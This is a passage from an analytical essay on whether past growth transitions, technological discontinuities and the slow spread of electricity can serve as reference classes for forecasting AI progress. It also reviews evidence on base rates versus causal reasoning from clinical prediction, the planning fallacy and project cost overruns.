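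Historians have many other explanations for the Industrial Revolution. Robert Allen emphasizes that wages were high and coal was cheap in Britain, so machines that saved labor by burning coal paid for themselves there first. Douglass North and Barry Weingast emphasize institutions, particularly the settlement of 1688, which made it harder for the king to seize property or default on his debts.

Coal or parliaments could explain the Industrial Revolution without removing it from Hanson's reference class or Kremer's. They may explain only why it began in Britain in the eighteenth century. To find out whether they explain more, we would have to know what would have happened without them. If another country would have industrialized by 1900 anyway, a growing world economy was likely to produce an industrial revolution somewhere, and the details of the British case hardly matter to a forecaster.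 If the world would still be farming, the Industrial Revolution was an accident and is little help in forecasting AI.

Erdil thinks the Industrial Revolution's start in Britain counts against Kremer's theory, because China and India had far more people. A defender could reply that ideas traveled across Eurasia, so the relevant population is the whole continent's. But this makes the theory harder to test, because it no longer predicts where in Eurasia a transition will start.

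Joel Mokyr distinguishes knowledge of how nature works from knowledge of how to make things. Earlier inventions such as the mechanical clock set off waves of progress that soon died away. In the eighteenth century, Mokyr argues, scientists and craftsmen began to learn from one another steadily, so that growth in either kind of knowledge made the other more valuable. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025) tests this account quantitatively, in part by checking whether the change came when he says it did. If Mokyr is right, the Industrial Revolution had a cause that the spread of farming lacked, so the two shouldn't be treated as instances of one pattern. AI might well still share that cause, because AI systems can already help with both theory and practical invention.

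The model in *On the Transition to Sustained Growth* (Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, 2025) supports the opposite answer. In the model, goods can be made in two ways. In the first, as in farming on a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less output than the last. The second has no such limit, so growth speeds up as workers move to it. A country where hardly anyone still farms has used up this source of acceleration, much as Pope thinks humans used up their reserve of wasted learning. If this shift were the only cause of faster growth, the Industrial Revolution would give us no reason to expect AI to speed up growth again, unless AI created a third way of making goods that was better than the second.

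### Counting transitions without explaining them

Erdil leaves the causes aside and asks how long growth modes last. He measures their length in doublings of output, using Hanson's 8.9 for hunting and 7.5 for farming. The industrial mode has lasted about 10 doublings so far. He assumes that a mode has the same chance of ending in each doubling, however long it has already lasted, and that we know nothing in advance about how large this chance is. The two completed modes and the unfinished one add up to 26.4 doublings. The probability that the current mode survives another x doublings is then:

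(26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

For two more doublings, or roughly 40 years at the rate Erdil uses, this gives a 0.86 probability of no new transition, and so about a 14 percent chance of one. To raise this to 50 percent, a forecaster would need evidence about six times as likely if a transition is near as if it is not. In 2022, Erdil thought that progress in AI came nowhere close to providing such evidence. Evidence of that strength now looks much easier to find.

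Past transitions became visible less than half a doubling time in advance, which today would be under ten years, so the next one may come with little warning. Nobody in 1400 could have known that industry would drive the next transition. Hanson is more hopeful, because his model implies that a new mode exists on a small scale long before it dominates. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double.

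One reader objected that two transitions are too few to reveal a law, and that calling the periods between them "phases" assumes a single phenomenon lies behind them. Forecasts from almost the same figures can differ widely depending on what the forecaster assumes. Hanson assumes that modes last for similar numbers of doublings and concludes that the next transition may already be overdue, while Erdil assumes that a mode's age doesn't affect how soon it will end and concludes that the transition is probably far off. The two completed modes lasted for similar numbers of doublings, which slightly favors Hanson, because under Erdil's assumption two lengths would be this close only about 9 percent of the time. But coincidences that likely are common, and no analysis of two lengths could settle which assumption is right.

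Erdil agreed that the evidence is thin, but answered that people who expect present growth to continue are also relying on a model, and a worse one, since growth rates have changed so much over thousands of years. He also looked beyond the count of past transitions, giving AI a 65 percent chance of being the cause if a transition came within about a century, because he could see no other technology that might plausibly take over the whole economy. By 2025, in the interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu expected AI that could do what people can do no earlier than 2045, and expected the economy to double every year once it arrived. Growth would then be about 15 times faster than today, a far smaller speed-up than any in Hanson's preferred model.

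## How do forecasters fare when they let causal explanations override base rates?

There have been too few past transitions for Hanson and Erdil to settle their dispute by checking which method has worked better on them. Clinics, classrooms and building sites provide far more cases, and researchers there have compared people who follow base rates with people who set them aside for a causal reason.

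### The broken leg

The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 to predicting a person's behavior from group statistics. He argued that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular delinquent from such a home doesn't necessarily have an 80 percent chance of doing so. In Allport's view, the delinquent's future depends on the causes in his own life, and anyone who knew them all could predict it almost perfectly.

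Nobody knows every cause of an outcome. Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, asked how well people predict with the causes they do know. His 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* collected about 20 studies that compared clinicians' judgments with a formula or table based on past cases. The statistical method did as well or better in every study.

Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to ignore the formula. Suppose a sociologist uses an equation based on a professor's age, subject and introversion to calculate a 0.90 probability that the professor will go to the movies tonight. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible sociologist would disregard the equation.

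Overriding the base rate because of a broken leg is unusually safe. Anyone can verify that the leg is broken, and we know from experience that people with broken legs mostly stay home, so the sociologist is moving the professor to a narrower reference class with a well-known base rate. A broken leg also keeps him at home whatever his reasons for going out before. The absent-mechanism argument usually has less support. If the professor always went to the movies because a colleague drove him, and the colleague has moved away, he might still take the bus.

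People make too many exceptions to statistical rules. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), when there were nearly 100 comparisons of clinicians with formulas. They concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula introduce more errors than they correct. They describe a study by Leli and Filskov in which a rule for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction was right in 83 percent of new cases, while experienced clinicians using the same test results were right in 58 percent. Seeing the rule's answers raised the clinicians' accuracy to 75 percent, still below the 83 percent they would have reached by always agreeing with the rule.

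An intelligent forecaster can lose accuracy by overriding a formula too often. Suppose a hypothetical formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. A forecaster overrides it in 30 cases and corrects 12 of its 20 errors, but the other 18 overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one, so accuracy falls to 74 percent. A more cautious forecaster who overrides it only five times, and is right in four of them, reaches 83 percent.

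*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, reviewed 136 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with a formula's. The formula was clearly better in 63, the clinicians in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 65. On average, the formula was roughly 10 percent more accurate. These figures don't show how often overrides succeed, because most of the studies compared a formula with a clinician working without it. In most of the eight studies where clinicians did better, they had information that the formula lacked, as the family doctor did.

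The formulas in these studies were also more refined than crude base rates, because they weighted several features of each case by how well those features had predicted past outcomes. So the evidence supports dividing a reference class by features that have been predictive before, but gives much less support to inventing a new division for the case at hand.

### Blaming the in-laws

Unlike clinicians, who explain other people's behavior, people planning their own work have an extra motive for finding their past record irrelevant, because they want to finish early. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, describe an academic who takes home a full briefcase every Friday and never gets through it. She blames last weekend's failure on a visit from her in-laws. They are away this weekend, so she expects to finish everything.

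This is an everyday version of the absent-mechanism argument. Her explanation of last weekend may be true, but like the town engineer, she has ruled out only some of the things that could go wrong.

Buehler and colleagues ran five studies to test whether people reason like this. In the first, 37 psychology students near the end of their honors theses predicted when they would hand them in. The 33 who finished during the study had expected to take 34 days on average, but took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half of the 37 finished by that date.

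In the third study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school assignment. Of their thoughts, 71 percent were about how the work would go and only 1 percent were about problems with earlier assignments. The students then explained one occasion when they had finished something late and one when a friend had. Independent raters judged the causes students gave for their own lateness to be more temporary and more specific to that one project than the causes they gave for their friends' lateness.

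The fourth study tested whether reminding people of the past would help. The researchers gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group predicted when they would finish it without any prompting. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and wrote a plausible story, based on past experience, of how that could happen.

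| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled them and connected them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering the record made little difference, because students could still think it didn't apply. Connecting the record to the task removed the optimism, but the third group's predictions were no closer to the truth than anyone else's. They were too late about as often as they were too early, so the errors cancelled out on average.

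Afterward, students who had finished later than they predicted rated the reason as more temporary and more specific to this kind of work than punctual students did. Buehler and colleagues admit that some of them may have been right. People with more disrupted lives may finish late more often, and the disruptions may really be temporary.

The students were also partly right to think this assignment was different, though they overestimated how different it was. They said they usually finished about a day before a deadline, so a forecast based only on their record would have been nearly six days for those with a week and nearly 13 for those with two. That forecast would have been much too pessimistic, because they finished after 4.3 and 9.1 days on average.

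Outsiders made the opposite mistake and overestimated how long the work would take. In the fifth study, 123 other students predicted when members of the unprompted group would finish. Nearly half of these observers mentioned the person's past record, compared with 2 percent of the people doing the work. The observers expected the work to take 8.5 days, but it took 6.8. The workers had underestimated the time by 1.3 days on average.

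In a doctoral thesis on the same problem, Thomas found that people who had already done all or much of a task were more accurate in estimating how long it would take, and concluded that people do use their experience rather than ignoring it. But it is much harder to argue that this time is different when the task is the same.

### Managers who think their project is unique

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) looked for the same habit among professionals. In *Uniqueness Bias*, they asked the leaders of 219 completed IT projects how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 10, that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Among the 167 projects for which the researchers had cost records, each extra point was associated with an overrun about five percentage points larger. Projects rated 10 had a 37 percent risk of exceeding their budget by 76 percent or more, compared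 with 1 percent for those rated 1.

The researchers then looked for precedents for the 59 projects rated 7 or higher, and found one for each in the same organization or industry. One manager had given a 10 to the installation of a standard warehouse software package. His company had already installed it at nearly 1,000 other sites, but never in the Czech Republic.

*The Uniqueness Trap* (2025), the group's article for managers, calls uniqueness bias the cause of the overruns, which is a firmer claim than the evidence supports. The leaders gave their ratings after the projects had ended, and someone whose budget has doubled has a good reason to remember the project as unique. The working paper concedes that its analysis can't rule this out, though the researchers think the bias more likely came first. They also found no link between the ratings and late completion, which fits poorly with a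 theory that grew out of people's failure to predict when they would finish.

A precedent shows only that there was a record to start from, which the manager apparently never looked for. The manager may still have been right to see an important difference, since the Czech installation might have faced unfamiliar tax rules or suppliers.

A Swedish official made better use of such a record when he had to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power plants. Almost nobody had done this before, and Flyvbjerg at first told him that he couldn't help. But consultants had given the official a lower risk of overspending than Flyvbjerg had found for ordinary roads and railways. The official thought this made no sense for such unfamiliar work, which would take decades. He proposed using the road and rail figures as a minimum, and this became national policy. His argument assumed only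 that whatever makes roads go over budget would be at least as strong in a longer and less familiar project.

### Budgets built from the record

If planners dismiss the record of past projects too readily, requiring them to use it should improve their forecasts. In 2003, the British Treasury made reference class forecasting compulsory for large public projects. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 50 earlier projects from a Treasury review with 39 large transport projects approved after the change. The average overrun was 38 percent in the earlier group and 5 percent in the later one.

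Most of that improvement could come from simple arithmetic. If projects estimated at £100 million cost £138 million on average, adding 31 percent to every estimate raises the average budget to £131 million and cuts the average overrun to about 5 percent, even if officials are no better at telling which projects will go wrong. As with the students who connected the past to their assignment, the forecasts were about right on average, but individual ones could be far off. The British projects still ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over.

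That is still useful to a treasury, which pays for all the projects and can offset the expensive ones with the cheap ones. It is less useful to someone making a single forecast.

Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones whose planners had simulated possible costs instead of using a reference class. The American budgets were sufficient 53 percent of the time, against a target of 70 percent, while the British budgets were sufficient 62 percent of the time, against a target of 50 percent. This makes it less likely that general improvements in construction explain the British result. But the two countries differ in other ways, the earlier British review wasn't limited to transport, and Park left out canceled projects, which may have been the worst. A generous budget may also encourage people to spend it, so some projects may have come in on budget only because the budget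 was larger.

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, applied several forecasting methods to data from real projects. Reference class forecasts of both time and cost were more accurate than those from simulation or from a standard method that projects the final cost from progress so far. Park points out that tests like this one use completed projects, so the forecasts were not subject to the politics of getting a project funded.

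### When knowing the causes helps

So far, people have mostly used causal explanations as excuses for ignoring a base rate, but these explanations can also help people use one. Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum showed this in *The Role of Causality in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2007) with a well-known puzzle about breast cancer screening. Suppose 2 percent of women have cancer and all of them test positive, but so do 6 percent of the women without it. Of every 100 women, two with cancer and about six without it test positive, so a woman with a positive result has about a 25 percent chance of having cancer. Many people give a much higher figure because they forget how rare the disease is.

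Krynski and Tenenbaum asked people how likely it was that a woman who tested positive for cancer had it. They told some people only that healthy women sometimes test positive, and told others that this happens because a harmless cyst can look like a tumor. Both groups got equivalent numbers, but more people answered correctly when they knew about the cysts. The explanation gave them a second possible cause to compare with cancer, and to compare the two they had to consider how common each was.

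Simon McNair and Aidan Feeney found limits to this effect in *Whose Statistical Reasoning Is Facilitated by a Causal Structure Intervention?* (2015). In two experiments with similar problems, the causal version helped only people who were already good with numbers, and in the second experiment it produced no overall improvement.

The academic used a cause to dismiss her record, while the people who knew about the cysts used one to work out what the statistics meant. The experimenters also gave those people the correct causes and exact rates, whereas a forecaster who explains the human jump has to find the causes and guess the rates.

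Forecasting tournaments come closer to that situation. Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers in a tournament funded by US intelligence agencies estimated the chances of events such as elections, wars and changes in oil prices. Welton Chang and colleagues report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that the organizers randomly chose some volunteers for less than an hour of training. Trained forecasters were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than untrained ones in each of the four years. The training taught them to look for comparison classes, and forecasts that cited one tended to be more accurate than those that didn't.

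The same training also covered statistical models, updating on news and learning from mistakes, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from base rates. People who cite a comparison class may also be more careful in general. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2022) later analyzed forecasters' written reasons and found that the best forecasters mentioned comparison classes more often than others did, and were more likely to weigh conflicting arguments and try to reconcile them. The best forecasters apparently used both the record and the details of the case.

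An older study by Philip Tetlock, who helped to run the tournament, suggests that causal reasoning does harm when it relies on one big theory. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. Experts who explained most things with a single theory did worse than those who drew on many smaller ideas. When the single-theory experts' forecasts failed, they often said that they had almost been right or that some freak event had interfered. Like the academic with the in-laws, they found a particular cause for each failure and remained confident.

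### Forecasts of AI progress

Nearly all of this evidence comes from events that happen often, resemble one another and have outcomes that are soon known. Clinicians see hundreds of patients, students hand in assignments every few weeks, and most tournament questions are settled within a year or so. Transitions are rare, differ from one another and take longer to play out. The evidence shows that people are too quick to treat the case at hand as an exception to a reliable base rate, but it doesn't show how much to trust a base rate drawn from three or four dissimilar cases.

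Forecasts of AI progress are closer to the ones Pope and Hanson want to make, because forecasters have had to decide whether a technology would keep to its past pace. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, the people best known for using base rates, had outstanding records in earlier tournaments, but they and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

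An earlier tournament produced a similar order. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about long-term risks and some nearer events, including whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. According to the institute's 2025 review, superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Models from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

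Neither record shows how each person made their forecast, and nobody randomly assigned some forecasters to use past rates and others to reason about causes. The records therefore don't establish that superforecasters relied on base rates, or that doing so made their forecasts less accurate. Experts may have done better because they understood how AI works, or only because they had seen more recent results.

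One of Todd's examples allows a rough check. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July. By the companies' own figures, the total had grown roughly fourfold during 2025, from about $7 billion to about $29 billion. Another year at that pace would have brought it to about $120 billion. The superforecasters' figure instead implied that growth would slow to about threefold, as one might expect from the record of other fast-growing companies, most of which slow down as they get bigger.

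But the expected slowdown accounts for little of the error. Threefold growth would have put revenue at about $51 billion halfway through 2026, and fourfold growth at about $59 billion. A forecaster who had extended the 2025 rate would still have been about $40 billion short. Growth sped up, and the two companies' past growth could not have shown that it would. In this case, relying on past rates seems to have been the main problem, whichever past rates the forecaster chose.

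Todd, who was more optimistic than most, made a similar mistake about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He predicted that the best AI would solve 32 percent of them by the end of 2026, but by September models were solving 94 percent.

An older benchmark shows more clearly how a past rate can fail. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues published MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model they tested got 6.9 percent right. Larger models did a little better than small ones, and the researchers calculated that if this trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (its adjustable numbers) to reach 40 percent. In June 2022, Google's Minerva reached 50.3 percent with 540 billion (5.4 × 10¹¹) parameters.

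The trend measured only the effect of making a model larger. But Google trained Minerva on a large collection of mathematical and scientific writing, had it write out its working, and took the most common of many answers to each problem. Anyone who understood why earlier models scored so badly had grounds for doubting the extrapolation. Yudkowsky objects to extending a curve past a change in its causes, and he would have been right in this case.

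Yet knowing the causes didn't reliably produce better forecasts of the same benchmark. In 2021 Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict future scores on MATH. They expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, which was far too low, and 52 percent by 2025. Steinhardt, who had helped create the benchmark and knew the field much better than they did, was surprised that they expected such fast progress.

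The many forecasts that Todd scored are also less independent than they look. If AI systems improve faster than expected, their test scores, revenue and use all tend to beat forecasts together. Progress sped up over the 18 months he scored, so the people who expected the most progress were bound to score well. In other periods, people who reasoned from causes have predicted progress too early. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research did much to create modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals were still short of radiologists five years later.

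## How should a forecaster use a class whose members have been explained?

People have misjudged AI both by extending past rates and by trusting their knowledge of causes, so a forecaster can't simply side with the record or with the explanation. She has to estimate how much of the record survives the explanation. She could do it like this:

1. Write down what the class is meant to show. It could be that jumps happen at all, how often they happen, how large they are or how fast they unfold.
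2. Estimate the chance that the explanation of the past case is right.
3. Supposing that it is, estimate the chance that the mechanism will be absent from the new case at the date of the forecast.
4. Supposing both, estimate the chance that no shared cause remains.
5. Forecast the new case twice, once as if the argument holds at every step and once as if it fails somewhere, and weight the two forecasts by their chances.
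6. Do the same with the cases that point the other way.

The first step matters because a case usually still has some use after it has been explained. The fire gives the baker in the second town no reason to expect a jump in her own sales, but the other bakery's rise from 200 loaves a day to 380 still shows that a bakery's sales can nearly double.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster is 70 percent sure that Pope has explained the human jump correctly. If he has, she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that his mechanism will be absent from AI in the year she cares about. If both are true, she thinks there is a 75 percent chance that no shared cause remains. The absent-mechanism argument then holds with probability 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42, so it is more likely to fail than to hold, even though she thinks each step is likely.

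She gives a jump in AI a 0.20 chance if the argument holds and a 0.60 chance if it fails. Her forecast is 0.42 × 0.20 + 0.58 × 0.60 = 0.43. The 0.60 is an average, because the argument can fail in several ways:

| What is true | Chance | Chance of a jump if so | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument holds | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.084 |
| The explanation is wrong | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.165 |
| The explanation is right, but AI will have the mechanism | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.112 |
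| AI will lack the mechanism, but a shared cause remains | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.070 |

The last column adds up to 0.43.

Both forecasts must already account for whether the argument holds. The 0.20 is what she would believe if the human jump told her nothing, and the 0.60 already includes whatever support the jump gives when the argument fails. Suppose her overall forecast before she read Pope was 0.45, partly because of the human jump. If she used that figure in place of the 0.20, she would count the jump twice and get 0.54, so reading a good argument against jumps would have raised her forecast of one. She would also count the jump twice if she worked out 0.43 correctly and then raised it because a jump has happened before.

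Multiplying probabilities also makes it easy to treat an argument unfairly. Someone 90 percent sure of each step would give the argument a 73 percent chance, which makes the forecast 0.31, and an opponent could make almost any argument look improbable by dividing it into ten steps. The sixth step of the procedure guards against this. Soares's inference from the human jump also has several parts, since some shared cause must exist, be at work in AI by the date in question, and be strong enough to produce a jump there.

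### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts, a small research group, assembled a class of past jumps to help forecast AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) started with inventions that might have caused sudden progress. For each one, it chose a measure the invention should have affected and collected that measure's history. It then compared each new record with the earlier trend and expressed the difference in years. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at that rate, but only five years have passed, so it is a jump of 95 years. The investigation called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly broke with a well-defined trend.

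*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, caused by 63 events. Only ten of those events caused a jump that was both large and robust: an Egyptian pyramid, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first nonstop flight across it, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the intercontinental missile, the atomic bomb and a new kind of superconductor. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one large, robust jump.

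Which number a forecaster should take from this class depends on her question. An average trend had a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust jump in any one year, or about 2 percent over twenty years, but these jumps supplied 14 percent of the total progress in an average trend. If she is asking whether AI will jump in the next twenty years, 2 percent is the better starting point. If she assumes that AI will eventually match human scientists and is asking whether it will get there in a jump, she should start nearer 14 percent.

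### Explaining the bomb

For about a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to about seven thousand years of progress at the old rate, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. The jump was so large because splitting atomic nuclei releases vastly more energy than rearranging molecules. Nobody has found a comparable store of untapped power in AI, so it seems reasonable to leave the bomb out of the class when forecasting AI.

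Removing the bomb from the class makes little difference. The share of trends with a large, robust jump falls from 32 percent to 30 percent (11 of 37). If nearly all the progress in explosives came from the bomb, the average share of progress from jumps falls from 14 percent to about 12 percent.

How the researchers chose their trends matters far more. They looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and warn that their rates are at best a loose upper bound. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere counted big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that a third of these would turn out to be large and robust, or 8 percent of all the technologies. He suspected that even this was too high. Arguing about fission would change a forecaster's estimate by two percentage points, while accounting for how the trends were chosen could change it by more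 than twenty.

The fission explanation also accounts for the size of the jump, but perhaps not for its suddenness. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, the AI Impacts researcher Rick Korzekwa points out that first versions are usually almost useless. He argues that the laser's physical advantage over other lights was at least as great as the bomb's over other explosives, yet the first laser wasn't much use because people could cheaply build a poor one and improve it. Uranium and plutonium were so scarce, and the wartime deadline so tight, that the bomb's designers had to solve the practical problems before they tested anything. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a bomb needs a critical mass of material to explode at all, and that even the crude, inefficient weapon that destroyed Hiroshima far outdid every conventional bomb.

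If Korzekwa is right, the cost of building and testing a technology helps determine how suddenly it arrives. That could apply to AI, where leading models are expensive to train but developers can try ideas on small models first.

The energy in a nucleus doesn't explain away every comparison between AI and nuclear technology either. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that people who make the comparison are often thinking of a different event, the moment when a pile of uranium goes from almost inert to extremely reactive. Yudkowsky's story about Fermi is one example. It is an open question whether AI research can feed on itself as that reaction did, and the energy of fission has no bearing on the answer.

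### What several jumps have in common

The other nine events have explanations too. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large was a good idea. It never filled its holds. The Paris gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, because the German army wanted to frighten Parisians and accepted poor accuracy and a tiny payload to do it. A forecaster who explained only the jumps, dropped each one as a special case, and kept all the smooth trends would get a biased rate.

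She should therefore examine the smooth trends just as closely. The study included two from AI, chess programs and image recognition, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years. But the image data covered only two years of competition before the breakthrough, and chess programs may have improved steadily because the computers they ran on kept getting faster at a steady rate.

Hanson relies on a much larger class of smooth cases. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argues that most innovation consists of many small steps, and that even a big idea usually needs lots of smaller ones to be useful. He also thought then that human-level AI was at least a century away. Progress since has been much faster than that suggests, but because fast progress can also be smooth, the class may still be a fair guide to suddenness despite being a poor guide to speed. Hanson said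 he would change his mind if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important differences in design between human brains and those of other primates.

The transatlantic flight and the missile share a cause, though the atomic bomb and the Paris gun have almost nothing in common. In 1903 the Wright brothers' airplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have reached Europe, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it didn't have the range, and airplanes kept getting faster for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. When one could make the crossing, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner.

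The missile had to cause a jump because an unpowered projectile must start at about 7,000 knots to make even the shortest crossing. Grace thinks someone who had watched rockets improve faster than airplanes could have predicted the jump.

In both cases, steady progress in one respect stayed hidden until something else passed a threshold. The same thing could happen in AI. A program that writes code fifty times faster than a person saves little time if somebody still has to check every line. If it became reliable enough that nobody had to check, most of the time savings would arrive at once. A forecaster who has explained the flight and the missile separately could miss this shared cause, so the fourth step of the procedure is to look for it.

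### The slow spread of electricity

The absent-mechanism argument can also point toward faster change. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity to argue that AI's economic effects will take decades. Electric motors appeared in the 1880s, but factories didn't become much more productive until the 1920s.

*New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarizes the economic historian Paul David's work on this delay and gives some of his figures. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Owners had built those factories around a single steam engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine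 with one big motor changed little. The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the whole building.

Critics answer that people can use a chatbot without rebuilding a factory. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) groups AI with social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread in years rather than decades. By August 2024, less than two years after the first popular generative AI product, 40 percent of American adults had used the technology, whereas personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years.

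The two sides are partly forecasting different things, and they would have seen this if they had written down what the class is meant to show. Smartphones are a good guide to how fast people start using a product, but electricity is a better guide to how fast a product changes what businesses produce. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that generative AI accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours in 2024.

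Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that AI will clearly speed up productivity growth within ten years. She would put it at 0.50 if electricity is no guide and 0.15 if it is. She is 90 percent sure that rebuilding caused electricity's delay and 70 percent sure that AI won't need similar rebuilding, but she gives only a 30 percent chance that the two share no other cause of delay. The critics' argument requires all three, so it holds with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.19. Her forecast is then 0.19 × 0.50 + 0.81 × 0.15, or about 0.22.

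The forecaster has good reason to expect a shared cause here. An IMF article (2025) describes how steam power required moving workers into factories, electricity required new production lines, and computers required companies to reorganize their offices. Steam, too, had little effect on growth for decades, until after 1830. The immediate obstacle differed each time, as the graveyard and the asbestos did for the town's late buildings, but each time people had to reorganize their work before they got much benefit.

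The best reply is that AI may be able to do some of the reorganizing. A motor could not redesign the factory around it, but a capable AI might rewrite a company's software, retrain its staff or run a new company that has no established practices to change. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself and soon become able to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. If this persuaded the forecaster to raise her 30 percent to 80 percent, her forecast would rise from 0.22 to 0.33.

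Narayanan and Kapoor respond in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the obstacles lie outside the technology, so improving its design won't remove them. American air traffic control still uses equipment from the mid-20th century, although its drawbacks are obvious. This argument is strong for air traffic control, where no newcomer can open a rival service, but weaker for industries where a faster competitor can take an old company's customers.

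Anyone who dismisses electricity as a precedent for AI because AI needs no new factories should be equally willing to dismiss the human jump because AI has no huge reserve of wasted learning. A forecaster may still treat the two cases differently, since electricity resembles steam and computers while the human jump has no similar cases. But she should be able to point to a difference like that, not just to the conclusion she prefers.

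### Combining classes and models

A forecaster who can't decide between electricity and smartphones can use both. In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser advises using several classes, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting the result for anything else the forecaster knows about the causes. He gives the example of choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Online reviews, a friend's opinion, and your own history with that kind of food each provide a forecast of how much you'll enjoy it. If you have just eaten a miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, you should adjust the combined forecast, because none of the three sources accounts for that.

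A forecaster can also count the same argument twice when making this adjustment. Suppose she estimates a 0.60 chance of a jump in AI from the human jump and a 0.14 chance from technological trends. Equal weights give 0.37. If she accepts most of Pope's argument, she might cut the weight on the human jump to a quarter, which gives about 0.26. If she then lowers the 0.26 because AI lacks the reserve that humans had, she is using Pope's argument a second time.

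Classes can also overlap. Hanson, Roodman and Erdil draw on much the same history of population and output, so averaging their forecasts is more like combining three interpretations of one record than combining three separate records.

Muehlhauser deliberately writes of "combining" models rather than averaging them, a distinction of some importance to statisticians. Standard Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one model is true and weights each model by the probability that it is the true one. Nuclear TALENT's *Model averaging and mixing*, a chapter written for physicists, explains that this works only if the true model is among those being averaged. Suppose one class puts the rate of some event at 60 percent and another puts it at 10 percent, and the event then happens in 30 of 100 new cases. Both classes are wrong, but the data fit the second about 20 times better. Someone who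 began with equal confidence in each would now put 95 percent of the weight on the second and forecast 12 percent, even though the event had just happened 30 percent of the time. A method that lets both classes be partly right could put 40 percent of the weight on the first and 60 percent on the second, and so forecast 30 percent.

Nobody has 100 new cases of a transition, so forecasters have to choose the weights by judgment. But the example is a reason not to argue over which class is right when each may capture only some of the causes.

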